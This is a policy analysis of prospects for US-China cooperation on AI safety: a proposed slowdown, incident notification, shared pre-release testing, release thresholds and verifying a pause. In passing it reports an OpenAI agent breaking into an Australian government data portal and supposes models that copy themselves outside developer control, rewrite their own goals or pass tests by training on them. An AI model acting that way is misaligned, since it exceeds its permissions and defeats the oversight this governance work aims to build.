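China is also building its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Asia Times reports that a year later, at its conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South. Such a group could spread Chinese standards and models, but unless Washington takes part, it is poorly suited to settling what OpenAI and Zhipu should tell each other's governments. Xi has meanwhile urged the United Nations to lead on regulation.

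### The proposals to slow down

In June, Anthropic and OpenAI supported a pause only if well-resourced rivals, including Chinese ones, stopped too. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed.

In his essay, Amodei acknowledged that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). Two days later, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. Castillo and Chan present this as an answer to the chip restrictions, while Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will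 only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents it as an answer to the slowdown. On either reading, the reply doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a proposal for equal limits without the chip controls.

OpenAI and Anthropic did slow some of their own work. OpenAI temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September and asked about a quarter of its production engineers to focus on safety, according to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model until at least January and moved more than 100 employees to alignment, security and monitoring. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text.

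On 30 November both companies asked for rules that would also bind their rivals. OpenAI proposed limits on how intelligent AI systems may become, with each increase allowed only after proof of adequate safeguards. Amodei offered five principles for American legislation, including a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

Senior Chinese advisers rejected the general idea at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, thought evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

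But they did not reject every limit. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals. A model that designs its successor with little human involvement could well be such a system, so Gao's restriction and Amodei's speed limit overlap. Negotiators would probably make more progress by discussing that overlap than by asking China to endorse an industry-wide slowdown.

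The advisers don't speak for the labs. The lab leaders' own record before the November proposals is mixed, with Yang Zhilin's remark about fear on one side and Zhang Peng's signature on the superintelligence statement on the other. Zhipu's schedule is perhaps better evidence, since the company expected to launch GLM-5.5, by far its largest model, in the same month that Anthropic was holding back its next one.

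### Incident notification

Among possible joint measures, incident notification is the closest to existing. It should solve a problem raised by researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If an American company's AI agents accidentally entered sensitive Chinese infrastructure, Washington would have no obvious way to assure Beijing that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

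In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. A channel between governments would not have helped during those three months, because officials can share only what they know. Each government first needs its country's companies to report incidents to it quickly.

Both countries have some of this in place. California's reporting deadlines help, though the reports go to the state, not the federal government, and China's national emergency plan covers AI security incidents. The Trump administration also has a voluntary accord with six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By the end of December they are to announce a process for keeping their models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

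Closed labs are better placed to report attacks because their models run on servers they control, which keep records. If someone carries out an attack with GLM-5.3 on rented machines, Zhipu may never hear about it. Anyone can download open Chinese models like this one, so an attack made with one is little evidence of who is behind it. But Bessent has blamed "any" AI-based attack on Chinese models, and it would be easy to go from there to blaming the Chinese state. The channel could help establish who was responsible, since Beijing could use it to say what it knows and American investigators could share evidence about who rented the machines.

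Commercial pressure discourages labs from reporting incidents. Zhipu's managers have seen their share price fall after a rival released a good model, so they can guess that news of a runaway agent might also lower it. Confidential reports would reduce this risk. They would also make it harder for the public to see whether anyone used the channel, but that seems acceptable at the start.

Gong wants the two countries to agree first on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. A short list would be enough for now: an agent that enters another country's systems without permission, a model that copies itself outside its developer's control, and the theft of an unreleased model's weights. The first message would need to include only what happened, whether it has stopped and whether anyone intended it. Neither side would have to reveal how its models work.

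### Shared testing

Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging methods is easy, since the Shanghai laboratory's tests for hacking and biological weapons already resemble Western ones. Running the same tests on both countries' models is harder, as is giving each country's testers access to the other's models before release.

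American and British testers can run open-weight Chinese models without their makers' help, but Chinese testers can't do the same with Claude or GPT. So the US government learns a lot about Chinese models without giving anything in return, while the Chinese government learns little about American ones.

China's worry about Mythos matters here because Beijing has little reason to grant early access to Chinese models if it gets no warning of what American models could do to Chinese networks. Paul Triolo, another DigiChina contributor, suggests that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses. A modest version would be to tell Chinese maintainers about flaws that American models find in software both countries use, which would give China some of the benefit of Mythos without giving it the model.

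Chinese labs cannot recall open weights after publishing them, so a lab that wants useful outside tests has to arrange them before publication, through an API or a neutral laboratory. A late result is less serious for an American lab, which can still withdraw a closed model.

Money matters less here than in the other measures because official testers can finish in a few weeks, and a lab can sell access in the meantime. Leaks are the bigger commercial worry for both Chinese and American labs, since a competitor could learn how good an unreleased model is from its test results. Under the White House accord, American labs have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December to monitor model safety. If Chinese labs also hired auditors, both countries' auditors could run the same tests and exchange only the results. The questions would have to stay secret and change often, so that no lab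 could pass by training on them.

### Release thresholds

The US and Chinese governments have no joint thresholds above which a company must add protection or hold a model back. The malicious-code entry in China's draft export rules comes closest.

The same threshold would affect closed and open-weight labs differently. A closed lab whose model exceeds it can add safeguards, as Meta did with Muse Spark, or sell only to vetted customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Zhipu has neither option and would have to keep the weights private. Chinese negotiators could reasonably object that a uniform rule would mostly restrict their companies.

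One answer is to set separate thresholds for selling access and for publishing weights. Suppose both countries agreed that a model above a certain score for writing exploits must be available only through an API for six months, while defenders use it to find and repair flaws. American labs that publish weights would have to wait too. Chinese labs are about six to seven months behind, so when one of them reached the threshold, defenders would often have had half a year with American models already, and the delay would give them six more months.

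Commercial pressure is less of an obstacle to such a delay than it was a year ago, because labs have found that they can sell a model before giving it away. But a lab that waited alone would still lose foreign users to its Chinese rivals, so Beijing would have to impose the delay on all Chinese labs.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the discussion in Hong Kong, raised a problem that applies in both countries. Companies may not know in advance when a model will cross a limit. Zhipu, for example, was surprised by GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Companies would therefore have to test during training as well as at the end, and set the threshold some way below the level they fear.

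### A verified slowdown

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that a pause would have to be verifiable. How hard that is depends on what has to slow down.

A very large pretraining run is difficult to hide. Take the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in California's law and Beijing's draft. An H200, the best Nvidia chip China may buy, can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in training, so the run needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

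or nearly 100,000 chips for a month. Inspectors could look for a cluster of that size through its power supply, its purchases and the records of the data centre.

Reinforcement learning is much harder to spot. A model learning this way spends most of its time generating answers, which from outside the building looks a lot like serving customers. It can also improve a model a great deal, as Zhipu's step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 showed. An agreement that stopped only new pretraining would have allowed that step. To detect reinforcement learning, inspectors would have to see what the chips were computing, which means access to a lab's most valuable secrets.

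Openness helps a little, because published weights and technical reports let outsiders estimate how much computing a finished model took, but they contain no information about models still in training. Anyone with chips, including companies and governments outside the agreement, could also go on improving the models that are already public. Outsiders can't do this with closed models, but they have almost no way to tell whether a closed lab has stopped work or only stopped releasing models.

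American chip policy makes verification harder. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told Congress he believes people are smuggling machines that contain its chips. A Chinese lab that relies on smuggled or rented chips can't show them to inspectors without losing access to them. Alibaba is training its next Qwen flagship on in-house chips and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The US government can trace these chips less easily than Nvidia's.

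A pause would also require Chinese labs to accept second place while the chip controls continued. Amodei puts the American lead at six to twelve months, which makes a pause easier for American labs to propose. Zhipu also faces a deadline in September 2027, when its bondholders can ask for their money back. American labs have their own investors to satisfy, and Altman said OpenAI's slowdown had done real harm to its competitive position.

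The most likely version is therefore narrow. Both countries could require a person to approve each new training run that AI systems have designed, and keep records that an auditor can check. This would slow the process that worries Amodei and fit Gao's idea of restricting systems that change their own goals. It would still depend heavily on the companies' honesty.

### Is cooperation feasible?

Both countries have reason to cooperate, because a runaway agent or an AI-assisted attack on a power grid could harm either one. Mythos made Beijing take the threat of such attacks seriously. The two governments have also shown that they can build institutions quickly when they want to. They chartered the Board of Trade in May and had it operating by September. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve AI talks. Fudan University (2026)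 calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

The trade board is a less encouraging precedent than it looks. It has tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction to negotiate, and businesses in both countries want results. Even so, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that the first statements from Shenzhen gave no starting date for the tariff cuts. An incident channel, by contrast, benefits nobody until something goes wrong. And if Trump supports talks because the United States is ahead, he may withdraw that support once a Chinese model catches up.

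Both governments see AI mainly as a contest, which works against cooperation. Trump says that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent's delegation discussed guardrails in Shenzhen three days after the new chip restrictions, and on 4 December Guo accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks this makes it very difficult for the two countries to take aggressive action together, and Chan considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Each side also has grounds to suspect the other's safety arguments. Amodei coupled his with a request for chip controls, and Beijing's export rules protect solar technology as well as power grids.

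This is a strong argument against a verified slowdown, which would require each government to give up something it values based on the other's word. It is much weaker against incident notification. Washington and Moscow needed a hotline because they were rivals. They set one up in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and went on competing for decades. Telling Beijing that an agent has escaped wouldn't slow American labs, and Zhipu would lose no customers if China replied.

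Shared testing and release thresholds fall between these two. Companies would have to give up some time and some secrets, but neither government would have to accept second place. It could soon become clearer whether these measures are possible. If officials meet for the dialogue and produce even a one-page definition of an incident, they will have shown that they can settle technical details while their governments argue about chips. If the presidents leave Miami with only another promise of a "next exchange", the September agreement will start to look like a courtesy between two leaders who were getting along.
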